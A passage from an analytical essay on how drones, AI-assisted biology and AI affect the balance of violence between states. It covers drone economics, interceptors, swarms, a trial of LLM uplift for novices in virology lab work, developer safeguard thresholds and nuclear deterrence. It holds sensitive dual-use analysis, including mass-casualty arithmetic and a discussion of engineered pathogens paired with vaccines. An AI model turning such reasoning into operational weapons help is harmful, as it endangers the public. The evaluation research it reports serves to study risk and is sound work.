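These prices can also rise. Ukraine's American-made GMLRS guided rockets hit their targets nearly 70 per cent of the time in 2022 but often only about 8 per cent of the time in 2025, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Russia had learned to intercept them, so each hit took almost nine times as many rockets. Jamming causes a similar problem for FPV drones. Some now trail a fibre-optic cable, which no jammer can block, but the Kyiv Independent reports that the price of a 50-kilometre spool has risen from around $300 to around $2,500. Such a drone now costs about $3,000, most of it for the cable.

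### What autonomy adds

Most of these drones have a human pilot, and the radio link to the pilot is their main weakness. A jammer can drown out the pilot's signal. Even without jamming, the signal often fades as the drone drops behind trees or buildings just before it strikes.

Terminal guidance gets around this. The pilot picks out the target on a screen, and software stores what it looks like. The software finds the target again in each video frame and steers towards it, so the drone can fly the last few hundred metres without a link. Suppose a $500 drone hits a quarter of the time, so each hit costs $2,000. If guidance adds $200 to the price and doubles the hit rate, the cost per hit falls to $1,400. At that price, guidance lowers the cost per hit as long as it raises the hit rate above 35 per cent.

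Armies already use this kind of guidance. The Merops, an American drone that hunts other drones, needs a pilot to bring it within sight of its target and then attacks by itself. DroneXL (2026) reports a Ukrainian minister's claim that its hit rate has peaked at 95 per cent. Ukraine also uses the Hornet, an attack drone with a range of 150 kilometres. Summarised Essays (2026) says AI lets it operate where satellite navigation and communications don't work. The Hornet can also use a Starlink satellite link, so it is unclear how many of its strikes depend on AI.

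If software did more of the flying, each pilot could handle more drones. A pilot flying back-to-back 15-minute flights can strike at most four times an hour. A pilot who only had to approve one target a minute could strike up to 60 times an hour. Trained people are scarce, as well as drones. Russia planned to expand its drone forces from 101,000 people to 165,500 during 2026, and it cut operators' training from three months to two. But people still steer typical Ukrainian interceptor drones with goggles or from a ground station, according to FPRI (2026), an American think tank. Most of the gain from automation is therefore still to come.

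Drones in a swarm share what they see and divide the work. If ten drones each pick one of ten trucks at random and never miss, they hit 6.5 different trucks on average, because several choose the same one. Drones that coordinate could hit all ten. A swarm could also arrive from several directions at once, or send a replacement when a gun shoots one drone down.

In 2018, the chip company Intel flew 2,018 drones together in a light show, but they followed planned routes and didn't have to find anything. In October 2026, Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* mentioned an agreement that gives Britain Ukrainian battlefield data to develop AI swarms. This suggests that large swarms are still mainly a research project, while terminal guidance is in ordinary use.

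### Shooting them down

Until recently, defenders paid far more than attackers. Just Security reports that a Patriot interceptor missile costs more than $3 million, over 85 times the price of a Shahed drone. The manufacturer made about 600 of the most advanced type in a year, and Ukraine fired about 700 in four winter months. Russia launched about a hundred long-range drones a day in 2025, so firing one of these missiles at each drone would have used up a year's production in six days.

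Cheap interceptor drones have reversed this. The Sting, a Ukrainian quadcopter, costs about $2,500 and can fly at 315 kilometres an hour, while a Shahed cruises at about 185. If Ukraine needed three Stings to bring down each Shahed, it would spend $7,500 to destroy a $35,000 weapon. Even the Merops, an interceptor priced at about $15,000, costs less than half as much as a Shahed. By February 2026, interceptor drones accounted for more than 70 per cent of the Shaheds shot down over Kyiv, according to Ukraine's commander-in-chief (cited in DroneXL 2026).

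When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in 2026, Iran launched several thousand drones and about 500 ballistic missiles at targets across the Middle East, according to Kabachynskyi's *Ukraine’s Interceptor Drones Could Shield the Middle East From Iranian Shaheds*. Tom's Hardware's *US and Gulf states race for Ukrainian interceptor drones* reports that Ukraine sent interceptors and training crews to American forces and the Gulf states.

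But comparing the prices of two weapons leaves out the value of what the attacker would have destroyed. A $3 million missile is worth its price if it saves a power station. An article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the American military academy West Point, argues that air defence is mainly about reliability and that governments shouldn't buy interceptors on price alone. Cheap interceptors also can't catch ballistic missiles, which travel at thousands of kilometres an hour, so defenders still need Patriots for those.

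Each Shahed carries only 40 kilograms of explosive, so a defence that lets some through is still worth having, as London's was against flying bombs.

### Drones in lorries

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine used FPV drones to attack several Russian air bases, including one in Siberia more than 4,000 kilometres away. FPV drones can't fly anywhere near that far, so Ukraine's security service had smuggled 117 of them into Russia, hidden in wooden cabins on the backs of lorries. The drivers, who apparently didn't know what they were carrying, parked near the bases. The cabin roofs opened by remote control, and pilots in Ukraine steered the drones over Russian mobile phone networks.

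Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it hit about 20 and destroyed about 10. If each drone cost $2,000, Ukraine spent about $12,000 on drones for each aircraft hit, even by the American estimate. Some of the aircraft were long-range bombers that Russia no longer makes and that were part of its nuclear forces, so the raid also matters for deterrence.

The drones needed a range of only a few kilometres because lorries carried them the rest of the way. Smuggling therefore gives a short-range weapon the reach of an intercontinental one, and any country that lets in lorries and shipping containers is exposed. A group without an air force could do the same if it could get explosives and pass through customs.

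Smuggling is slow, however. The operation took a year and a half to prepare, and Jalopnik points out that no army could function if every strike took that long. Ukraine also had to avoid discovery throughout, and a plan with a thousand lorries would have given Russia many more chances to find one. Governments can respond by searching vehicles, building shelters and spreading aircraft out. So smuggled drones suit a surprise attack on a few valuable targets, but they are a poor way to sustain a war or kill a large part of a country's population.

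### Have drones revolutionised war?

*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) tests three claims made by people who think drones have revolutionized war: that drones favour attackers, let weak forces match strong ones, and make close combat unnecessary. It rejects all three after examining the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh.

They see air warfare as a contest between hiding and finding. Modern air defences destroy whatever they can detect, so an attacker needs decoys, jammers and well-trained crews to keep its drones alive. Azerbaijan's drones destroyed many Armenian vehicles in 2020, but Azerbaijan had extensive help from Turkey, and decoys had exposed Armenia's air defences. In the war's most important battle, about 400 Azerbaijani special forces soldiers marched for five days to the town of Shusha and fought at close range, in fog that kept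 Azerbaijan's drones from helping.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz thinks war has changed more than this. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, he says that recent wars "definitively show" that the character of warfare has changed. He calls this an era of "precise mass", in which armies can use large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons. In the Second World War, fewer than 20 per cent of bombs fell within 1,000 feet of their targets, according to *Stealth and Scale* (Horowitz and Schwartz, 2024). For decades afterwards, accurate weapons were expensive, so states could afford fewer of them. Now Iran can supply accurate drones to the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, who have cost shipping and the American navy billions of dollars.

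The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Horowitz and Schwartz think cheap drones will complement submarines and stealth aircraft rather than replace them, and that armies still need to combine different kinds of forces. Calcara and colleagues studied only large drones, those over 600 kilograms, and acknowledged that their evidence was not definitive. FPV drones are so much smaller and cheaper that these findings may not apply to them.

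Later evidence mostly supports Calcara and colleagues' view that drones do not favour attackers, though not for the reason they gave. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, told The Times in 2026 that drones would destroy armoured vehicles long before they reached the front, so soldiers on both sides could advance only on foot. In good weather, drones quickly find any troops who gather within 40 kilometres of the front. Calcara and colleagues expected air defences and jamming to limit drones. About three-quarters of FPV drones in Ukraine did fail to hit anything, but Ukraine made up for this by building more.

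The evidence gives less support to their view that drones don't help weaker states catch up. Ukraine's economy was about a twelfth the size of Russia's in 2025, yet Syrskyi said in June 2026 that Ukraine was using 1.7 to 2 times as many FPV drones as Russia. It didn't achieve this alone, since it had European money and, like Russia, buys most of its fibre-optic cable from China. Cheap drones have helped Ukraine hold its ground against a richer enemy, but they have not made the two countries equal, and Russia still has far more missiles.

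Close combat has survived so far. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that ground robots and drones had captured a Russian position without infantry for the first time in the war. That is an exception to what Calcara and colleagues found, but both armies still depend on infantry to take ground. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* cites the military analyst Amos Fox, who argues that drones cannot hold territory, seal borders or protect a population.

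Soldiers have adapted to drones, so cheaper killing has not always led to more casualties. Euromaidan Press reports that total Russian casualties fell to 418,000 in 2025, partly because Russia attacked in smaller groups. But drones also make it hard to rescue the wounded, so a larger share of them die. Early in the war about three Russian soldiers were wounded for every one killed, compared with about 1.3 by 2025. If these Ukrainian estimates are right, about 182,000 of the 418,000 died, rather than the 105,000 or so who would have died at the earlier ratio.

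On the ground, drones have made it easier to kill soldiers and harder to conquer territory. Nuclear weapons also protect territory, but by threatening whole populations, while drones have mostly threatened armies near the front.

### Could a swarm be a weapon of mass destruction?

Zachary Kallenborn, a specialist in drone warfare, argues in a Modern War Institute article that governments should put armed, fully autonomous drone swarms in the same class as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. He reasons that an owner can keep adding drones until a swarm could exceed any threshold for mass casualties, and that software cannot reliably tell a soldier from a civilian, especially when people are wounded, hidden or out of uniform.

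In the 2017 film *Slaughterbots*, a fictional arms maker claims that $25 million of drones could kill half a city. At $500 each, that money would buy 50,000 FPV drones. If they hit as often as Ukraine's do and each hit killed one person, they would kill about 13,500 people. This would be one of the deadliest attacks in history, but it would kill less than half the population of any large city. Smaller and cheaper drones might kill more people for the same money, since very little explosive can kill somebody at close range.

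Killing 30 million people might leave even a large country unable to function. On the same assumptions, a state would need about 110 million drones to do this. They would cost about $55 billion, which a great power could afford. But Ukraine's factories would take nearly 14 years to build them at 8 million a year, and the attacker would then have to bring them all within about 20 kilometres of their victims, who would fight back or at least stay indoors.

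Rifles can also kill any number of people, but only if enough people are willing to fire them. In Rwanda in 1994, a great many people took part in murdering more than half a million others in about a hundred days, mostly with machetes and simple firearms. Autonomous drones could do the killing without willing participants, which is the strongest reason to treat swarms as a new kind of danger. Deudney says security depends partly on the scarcity of the means of violence, and willing killers have always been one of those means. The danger may be greatest within a state, because a ruler with such weapons could attack citizens whom soldiers would refuse to shoot.

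Choussat (2026) thinks this could happen soon. He points out that an attacker who doesn't care whom it kills needs much simpler software than an army looking for hidden tanks. Drones can already recognise and follow people. Russian pilots have hunted civilians with FPV drones so often that people call it a "human safari", and a United Nations inquiry found that these attacks amounted to crimes against humanity. But a person chose each of those victims, and nobody has yet shown that a swarm can find and kill thousands of people in a defended city by itself.

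Kallenborn concedes much of this, accepting that swarms are unlikely to match most major nuclear weapons and that defenders could use air defences or hang nets. According to his summary, his longer study for the American air force concludes that swarms could cause mass casualties but would probably make a poor strategic deterrent. That is plausible, because a government is less likely to fear an attack if it can prepare for it and cannot tell how much damage it would do.

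The war in Ukraine has confirmed that countries can build millions of drones, but not that anyone can use a million at once, which Kallenborn's larger claims require.

### How drones score

| Part of the test | Drones in 2026 | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed | Usually a few at most per FPV drone, more when a Shahed hits a crowded building | Up to a city per warhead |
| Speed | About 15 minutes for an FPV drone, and 11 hours for a Shahed at full range | About 30 minutes between continents |
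| Distance | Up to about 2,000 km, or further with smuggling | The whole world |
| Cost | $350 to $80,000 per drone | Billions of dollars to start |
| Possible attackers | Dozens of states and many armed groups | Nine states |
| Defence | Cheap interceptors stop many drones | Nothing reliable against a large attack |

Drones score highest on cost and the number of possible attackers. In a Modern War Institute article, Kallenborn cites a count of 95 countries with military drones, but he doesn't say how many have armed ones. Armed groups can build drones without a state's factories because they can buy or print many of the parts.

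Drones score much lower on the number of people they can kill. Russia launched about a hundred long-range drones a day in 2025, which could have carried at most about 1,460 tons of explosive over the year. American bombers dropped more than that on Tokyo in one night in March 1945 and killed around 100,000 people. The United Nations recorded about 2,500 civilian deaths in Ukraine in 2025 from weapons of every kind. The comparison somewhat understates how deadly drones could be, because Tokyo's wooden houses burned easily and Ukraine has shelters and air defences. But a nuclear attack would overwhelm such protection.

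Drones therefore add to the already strong violence interdependence between neighbours such as Russia and Ukraine. They don't make it intense, because neither country could use them to destroy the other's society quickly. Drones matter much less between distant countries, except in rare surprise attacks with smuggled launchers.

A deadlier payload could raise the death toll from drone attacks more than better software could. Kallenborn notes that swarms could carry chemical weapons, in which case the number of deaths would depend mainly on the payload.

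## Could AI make biological weapons as decisive as nuclear ones?

Unlike a bomb, which kills only people near the explosion, a contagious disease spreads by itself, so an attacker who infected a few hundred people could kill millions. In 1918 and 1919 influenza killed about 50 million people, nearly 3 per cent of humanity, though nobody spread it deliberately. The same share today would be more than 200 million.

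An engineered pathogen is therefore more likely than a cyberattack or a drone swarm to kill as many people as nuclear weapons could. But nuclear weapons changed relations between states partly because governments could rely on them and make threats with them, and pathogens are much less reliable and much less useful for making threats.

### What made the bomb absolute

Bernard Brodie called the atomic bomb the absolute weapon because ordinary defence loses its meaning against it. He thought its main novelty was that it would "concentrate the violence in terms of time", since TNT and incendiaries could destroy a city just as effectively (Brodie 1946, *Implications for Military Policy*). A country can shoot down bombers, move its factories and call on allies if an air force needs months to wreck it, but it has no time to do any of this if the same destruction takes a day.

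Many of the scientists who built the bomb concluded that it favoured aggressors. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed it, called it a weapon of surprise and terror. Brodie replied that this was true only if the attacker had no reason to fear retaliation. A government gains little by destroying its enemy's cities a few hours before it loses its own, and even a good chance of retaliation should be enough to deter most governments. Brodie concluded that armed forces, which had existed mainly to win wars, would now have almost no useful purpose except to avert them.

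Brodie's argument assumes that the victim can still retaliate and knows whom to punish. He called doubts about the second assumption "almost too preposterous to be worth answering", because the world then had only two or three great powers and he expected any attack to follow a period of open hostility.

Brodie was impatient with people who demanded world government without asking whether it was feasible. He and Deudney largely agree about what the bomb can do, but Brodie thought deterrence could make anarchy bearable. A weapon as deadly as the bomb that couldn't support deterrence would therefore weaken Brodie's position and strengthen the case for something like Deudney's.

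### Bombs and germs compared

In 2002 the political scientist Susan Martin argued that biological weapons could protect small states the way nuclear weapons protect large ones. Biological weapons can kill as many people as nuclear weapons can and are much easier to get, so she expected their effects on world politics to be even more widespread, and on balance stabilising.

Koblentz (2004), in *Pathogens as Weapons*, accepts that biological weapons can be as deadly as nuclear ones, citing an American government estimate that a single anthrax attack could cause up to 3 million casualties, a toll that rivals a hydrogen bomb's. But he thinks they make a poor deterrent, because a state relying on them could not be sure of doing unacceptable damage after its enemy had attacked.

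Physicists can calculate what a given warhead will do to a city, but nobody can predict a biological weapon's effects with much confidence. They vary with the weather and the victims' response, and the only realistic test would be to infect a great many people. An attacker can wait for good conditions, but a retaliating state may not be able to.

Victims of a biological attack can also use vaccines, drugs and masks, which work best if they know what to expect. A state with biological weapons therefore has to keep them secret, but the weapons can't deter enemies who don't know about them. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq kept a reserve of missiles with chemical and biological warheads, and its commanders had permission to fire them if a nuclear weapon hit Baghdad. According to Koblentz, Israel and the United States learned of this policy only in 1995.

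The table separates diseases that pass easily between people from those that don't, because contagion changes most of the answers.

| | Nuclear weapons | Non-contagious disease, such as anthrax | Contagious disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deaths possible** | Up to a city per warhead, and possibly billions in a large war | From a few to perhaps millions per attack | From none to many millions |
| **Speed** | Minutes to hours, with more deaths later | Days to weeks | Weeks to years |
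| **Control** | Attackers choose the targets, but fallout and smoke spread | Mostly limited to the area attacked | Little or none once it spreads |
| **Reliability** | High, after many tests | Low | Very low |
| **Attribution** | Usually clear for a missile | Difficult | Very difficult, since it may look natural |
| **Use in retaliation** | Strong threat if the weapons survive an attack | Weak threat, because the effects are uncertain | Weaker still, because it may also kill the retaliator's people |
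| **Defence** | Nothing reliable against a large attack | Drugs and vaccines, if victims get them in time | Drugs, vaccines and keeping people apart |

Biological weapons are cheap. A 1969 United Nations study estimated that causing casualties over a square kilometre cost $800 with nuclear weapons and $1 with biological ones, but Koblentz says nobody knows how the study reached these figures. He gives a better comparison from around 2000, when developing a vaccine took eight to ten years and cost $300 million to $400 million, while turning a pathogen into a weapon took two or three years.

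Defenders have become faster since then. In 2020 the first Covid vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was still too slow to prevent millions of deaths. An epidemic that crosses the world in three months counts as a fast attack because a vaccine takes longer to arrive.

A pathogen still has to kill a very large share of the population to destroy a state. The 1918 influenza killed about 675,000 Americans, or roughly 0.65 per cent of the population, and the United States kept functioning and fighting a war. Smallpox was far deadlier in Mexico, where nobody had immunity to it. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives an estimate of five to eight million Aztec deaths in 1519 and 1520. That epidemic helped a small Spanish force and its local allies conquer an empire, so disease can in principle be decisive. The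 Spanish did not plan the epidemic, though, and most of them had probably acquired immunity in childhood.

### Why states gave them up, or said they had

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. His government said the weapons had unpredictable and uncontrollable effects and little military use. Soldiers who breathe in a germ can go on fighting for days, so a general can't use it to stop an attack. The wind may carry it to the wrong place. A contagious disease may also infect the attacker's own army and spread to its home country.

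Koblentz thinks people have read too much into this decision. The United States already had nuclear weapons for killing civilians on a huge scale, and officials also worried that its biological programme would encourage poorer countries to copy a cheap weapon. Nixon's decision is good evidence that biological weapons added little to the American arsenal in 1969, but not that they were useless to everyone.

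The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or keeping such weapons. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The Soviets developed contagious diseases, including smallpox and plague, as weapons and made plans to use them on cities. The political scientist John Steinbruner speculated that Soviet planners hoped to weaken Western Europe's cities enough for an army to occupy them. Western governments learned a great deal about the programme only after the director of one of its institutes defected in 1989.

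The convention has no inspectors. Negotiators tried for years to add a system of checks, but the talks collapsed in 2001. Inspection is difficult because vaccine makers and weapons makers use much of the same equipment, as Koblentz explains, and because governments and companies have legitimate laboratory secrets to protect. In Deudney's terms, the members promised to restrain one another but gave no one the means to check whether they complied.

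States seem to want to have biological weapons more than they want to use them. The American government suspected four states of having biological weapons programmes in 1972 and thirteen by the early 2000s. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official, says in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) that Russia, China and North Korea are still developing such weapons. Russia and China deny this. But no state is known to have used germs on a large scale since Japan did so in China before and during the Second World War.

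### Could AI remove the limits?

AI can do least about the delay between an attack and its effects. A germ has to multiply inside its victims before they fall ill, and spread from person to person to reach a whole country. Missile crews and submarines could still launch in the meantime, so disease is a very poor way to disarm a nuclear rival.

AI might do more to reduce uncertainty about a biological weapon's effects. If models could predict well how genetic changes affect a virus, a designer could choose its properties more reliably. But predictions about a new human disease are hard to trust until it has infected people, and its course also depends on how societies behave. In 2020 epidemiologists struggled to forecast Covid more than a few weeks ahead, even with millions of cases to study, and a general planning to use a new virus would have none.

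The most worrying possibility is that AI could solve the problem of blowback. A state might design a pathogen together with a vaccine, immunise its own people, and then release the disease. Koblentz notes that armies can already vaccinate their troops, and that aggressors are better placed to do so than defenders because they know which pathogen will be used. AI is speeding up vaccine research, so it could shorten vaccine development, which used to take a decade.

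Protecting a whole country is much harder than protecting an army. If a state of 300 million people vaccinated 80 per cent of them, and the vaccine worked in 90 per cent of recipients, 84 million people would remain unprotected. If half of them caught the disease and a tenth of those died, the state would lose 4.2 million of its own citizens. A rival of the same size with no vaccine would lose 15 million at the same rates. Widespread immunity might reduce the vaccinated state's losses by slowing the disease at home, but mutations could increase them by weakening the vaccine's protection, as happened with new variants of Covid.

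Even 80 per cent would be hard to reach in secret. In December 2002, a few months before it invaded Iraq, the United States announced a campaign to vaccinate soldiers and health workers against smallpox. By late 2003 it had vaccinated more than 500,000 soldiers and military health workers, but fewer than 40,000 of the 440,000 civilians it had hoped to reach. A dictatorship could force people to take a vaccine and lie about its purpose. But it would have to send hundreds of millions of doses to ordinary clinics, and a rival could learn the vaccine's real purpose from a single dose.

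A good vaccine would also give the attacker away. If a new disease killed people everywhere except in one country that had just immunised everybody, other governments would suspect that country, and those with nuclear weapons could retaliate. The plan makes more sense against a country that can't retaliate. Germs leave buildings and factories intact, so an immunised army could occupy the depopulated country. AI would then have made both destruction and conquest easy, which is the worst combination for states living under anarchy. But the disease would probably spread beyond the target country, and the attacker would make enemies of every other country the disease reached.

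Prior immunisation is therefore physically possible but a bad plan for most states. It suits a small group better, because a cult of a thousand people could vaccinate every member unnoticed and might not care what happened to the rest of the world.

### What AI adds so far

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a non-profit research group in Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners in a biology laboratory (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Active Site randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Over eight weeks the participants worked alone on five tasks that together stand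 in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they worked with does not cause disease.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, which was the main measure, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference is too small to show that AI helped or hindered, and two more successes in the AI group would have reversed it.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its designers had expected about 40 per cent of the AI group and 19 per cent of the internet group to succeed, but so few people finished that the comparison had little statistical power. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. People with AI did get further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, which Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*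 describes as a positive trend.

Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have made no difference, or even lowered the chance of success, but a fivefold improvement is very unlikely. Gains of 1.4 times on three independent tasks would multiply to about 2.7. But in the same analysis, the estimated gain across the core tasks was only 1.3 times, so the trial gives little support to the idea that small gains compound in this way.

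These results may understate the danger in 2026, because the trial used models from mid-2025 and most participants were not expert at using them. They may also overstate it, because the researchers provided a working laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to combine the separate tasks. The results also don't show how much AI would help trained biologists, who can recognise a bad answer.

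Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, which suggests that the models helped so little partly because people learn manual skills better by watching a demonstration. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the RAND Corporation later analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models also often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Better models would fix wrong advice sooner than they would make up for a lack of manual skill, so we should expect at least some of the gap to close.

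Results on written tests are very different. Zhang (2026) reports in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. Models alone often did better than the novices who used them. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on a set of difficult virology questions, leading experts averaged 22 per cent, novices with AI 28 per cent, and the newest models alone 55 to 61 per cent. These tests measure knowledge of laboratory work, and the trial suggests that beginners lack more than this knowledge.

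### What developers have found

AI companies set thresholds of biological capability that trigger stronger safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic applied such safeguards to Claude Opus 4 and called this a precaution. Based on its tests, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model could help someone make a weapon, though the tests had not shown that it could.

Anthropic went further in June 2026. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which reports safety tests, it concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers who already had substantial resources. But it judged that the model had not crossed its higher threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. These are a company's judgements about its own product, based on tests and expert opinion rather than a trial like Active Site's. Still, they suggest that the worry has widened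 from beginners to those with laboratories, including states.

In September Anthropic described five cases from the previous months in which people had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. One was a grant application, linked to a military research institute, for work that would make a virus spread more easily, according to *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026). Anthropic blocked the request. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the people in all five cases were working scientists, and that the company said it could not claim they meant any harm. Such research can also lead to vaccines. The cases are reasonable evidence that skilled people find AI useful for dangerous biology, but they don't show that any government has used it to build a weapon.

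AI models other than chatbots are also relevant. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute trained models on genomes instead of ordinary text and used them to write complete genomes for new viruses. Sixteen of the designs worked, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. These viruses were bacteriophages, which infect bacteria and can't infect people. Their genomes have about 5,000 letters, compared with about 30,000 for a coronavirus, and most of the designs the researchers tested did not work. A laboratory can sort working bacteriophages from failures in a dish in a few days, but it has no comparable way to find out how a new virus would behave in a human population.

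The experiment does prove that AI can design a working virus that does not exist in nature. An AI agent that could run such a design tool for its user might let many more people use the tool. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that an agent and a tool together may have abilities that testing each separately would miss. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* points out that there is no public evidence that an agent has started a biological weapons project by itself.

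### Who would use them?

The people most willing to start an epidemic have so far lacked the skill to do it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and apocalyptic beliefs. It released biological agents about a dozen times in the early 1990s, but nobody noticed because it had mistakenly used harmless strains. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed 13 people. A competent adviser might have caught its mistake with the strains, and AI could give the next such group that kind of advice.

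David Manheim, who founded a research group on catastrophic risks, told Transformer that most people don't want to commit terrorism. Those who do rarely have the necessary skill. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that AI will give it to them. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes Cambridge research which found that members of Boko Haram, an armed group in Nigeria, had used several chatbots for tasks including designing explosives.

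More skill would not raise the risk in proportion, because attackers also need a motive, materials and a way to avoid the police. The Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters to imagine a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the forecasters associated this result with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, though nobody can check that estimate.

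A deadly outbreak can start by accident. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat and did not admit the truth until 1992. Anthrax rarely passes between people, so the outbreak did not spread further. In 1977 a strain of influenza that had disappeared twenty years earlier spread around the world, and many virologists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. If AI leads more laboratories to make dangerous viruses, even for good reasons, such accidents will become more likely.

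### A danger between states, or one they share?

Biological weapons could kill enough people to make violence interdependence intense, but between rival governments their effect is weaker than that of nuclear weapons, because neither side can count on its germs to work or to spare its own population. Koblentz's objections from 2004 still hold, and AI has so far weakened them only a little. Accidents and small groups are the greater danger, and they threaten all states together.

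This danger can still set states against each other. Brodie thought a country would always know who had attacked it, but more than a hundred states already had the ability to develop biological weapons in 1993, by an American government estimate. After someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001, the FBI took almost seven years to name its culprit. AI might help investigators, but it might also help attackers design germs that current methods can't trace. Koblentz warns of a "catalytic war", in which a third party secretly attacks one country and leaves it to blame another. The Nautilus Institute's *Asia-Pacific Perspective on Biological Weapons and Nuclear Deterrence in the Pandemic Era* warns that a government could also mistake a natural outbreak for an attack, with a risk of nuclear escalation.

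Fear of a future attack can also lead to violence. In August 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan because officials believed it was linked to chemical weapons for al-Qaeda, though some doubted the intelligence at the time. If a few people in a rented laboratory could start a pandemic, governments would have many more such suspicions and stronger reasons to act on them.

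For Deudney's theory, it matters a great deal whether the threat comes from rival governments or from people inside their borders. Deterrence is the main reason to think states can live with nuclear anarchy, and it does nothing to stop a laboratory accident or a cult that welcomes death. So someone who accepts Brodie's argument about nuclear weapons can't simply extend it to biological ones. But the remedy may be narrower than the one Deudney proposes for nuclear weapons. Standing down missiles would not reduce the biological danger, but states could deal with much of it by letting inspectors into each other's laboratories, and they could keep their armies while doing so.

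The history of smallpox shows both how far cooperation can go under anarchy and where it fails. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together through the World Health Organization to eradicate the disease in the 1970s, despite the Cold War and with no government over them. The Soviet Union donated much of the vaccine, but it was also developing smallpox as a weapon, and no other country had the right to inspect its facilities.

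## Does AI weaken nuclear deterrence?

People who would reform anarchy between states rather than replace it rely on the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack to make anarchy tolerable. AI could undermine that ability without being a destructive weapon itself.

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that a state could defeat a rival's retaliation by destroying the weapons before launch, disabling the networks that carry the order to fire, or shooting the missiles down in flight. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, interviewed with her, thinks AI could help with all three. Both doubt it will help enough, mainly because the attacker would have to succeed almost perfectly.

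### Why 95 per cent is not enough

Suppose a surprise attack destroys 95 per cent of a state's 400 warheads, leaving twenty. If missile defences stop half of those, ten still explode, and each can wreck the middle of a city. Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, concludes in her summary that a first strike that destroyed 95 per cent of the warheads would leave the stakes unchanged.

If each of the 400 warheads were a separate target with an independent 95 per cent chance of being destroyed, the chance of destroying them all would be about one in 800 million (0.95 to the power of 400). For an even chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.83 per cent chance of destroying each one.

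Real warheads are grouped together, which changes the odds. Suppose the 400 are on five submarines, 80 on each, and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of sinking each submarine. On average 20 warheads still survive, but the attacker now has a 77 per cent chance of destroying them all and a 23 per cent chance of facing at least 80. A desperate leader might take that gamble. This is one reason the United States, Russia and China spread their weapons across submarines, land-based missiles and aircraft.

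Experts disagree about the value of a strike that destroys only part of an enemy's nuclear arsenal. According to Winter-Levy, the main academic view is that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10 per cent could still devastate the United States. American policy, however, has long aimed to limit the damage, on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. By that reasoning, an AI system that raised a strike's success rate from 70 to 95 per cent would matter a great deal, even if it could never disarm the enemy completely.

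### Silos

The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (International Security, 2017) that technology is making it harder for states to protect their nuclear arsenals. States have mainly protected their weapons by putting missiles in reinforced silos, hiding weapons, and building many of them. A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying such a silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance in 2017.

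Greater accuracy has made missile silos easier to destroy. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (Press 2023) reports that the most advanced American ballistic missile of the mid-1980s typically missed by 183 metres, while the average miss in 2010 was 90 to 120 metres. Halving the miss distance lets an attacker destroy the same silo with a warhead one-eighth as powerful. Accurate warheads can also explode in the air rather than on the ground. This causes far less fallout, so leaders may be less reluctant to order such an attack.

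AI has contributed little to the vulnerability of missile silos, whose locations are already known, but it could matter much more for weapons that depend on concealment. The vulnerability of silos also puts more pressure on leaders to launch early, because the surest way to keep a missile from being destroyed in its silo is to launch it before the enemy's warheads land.

### Submarines

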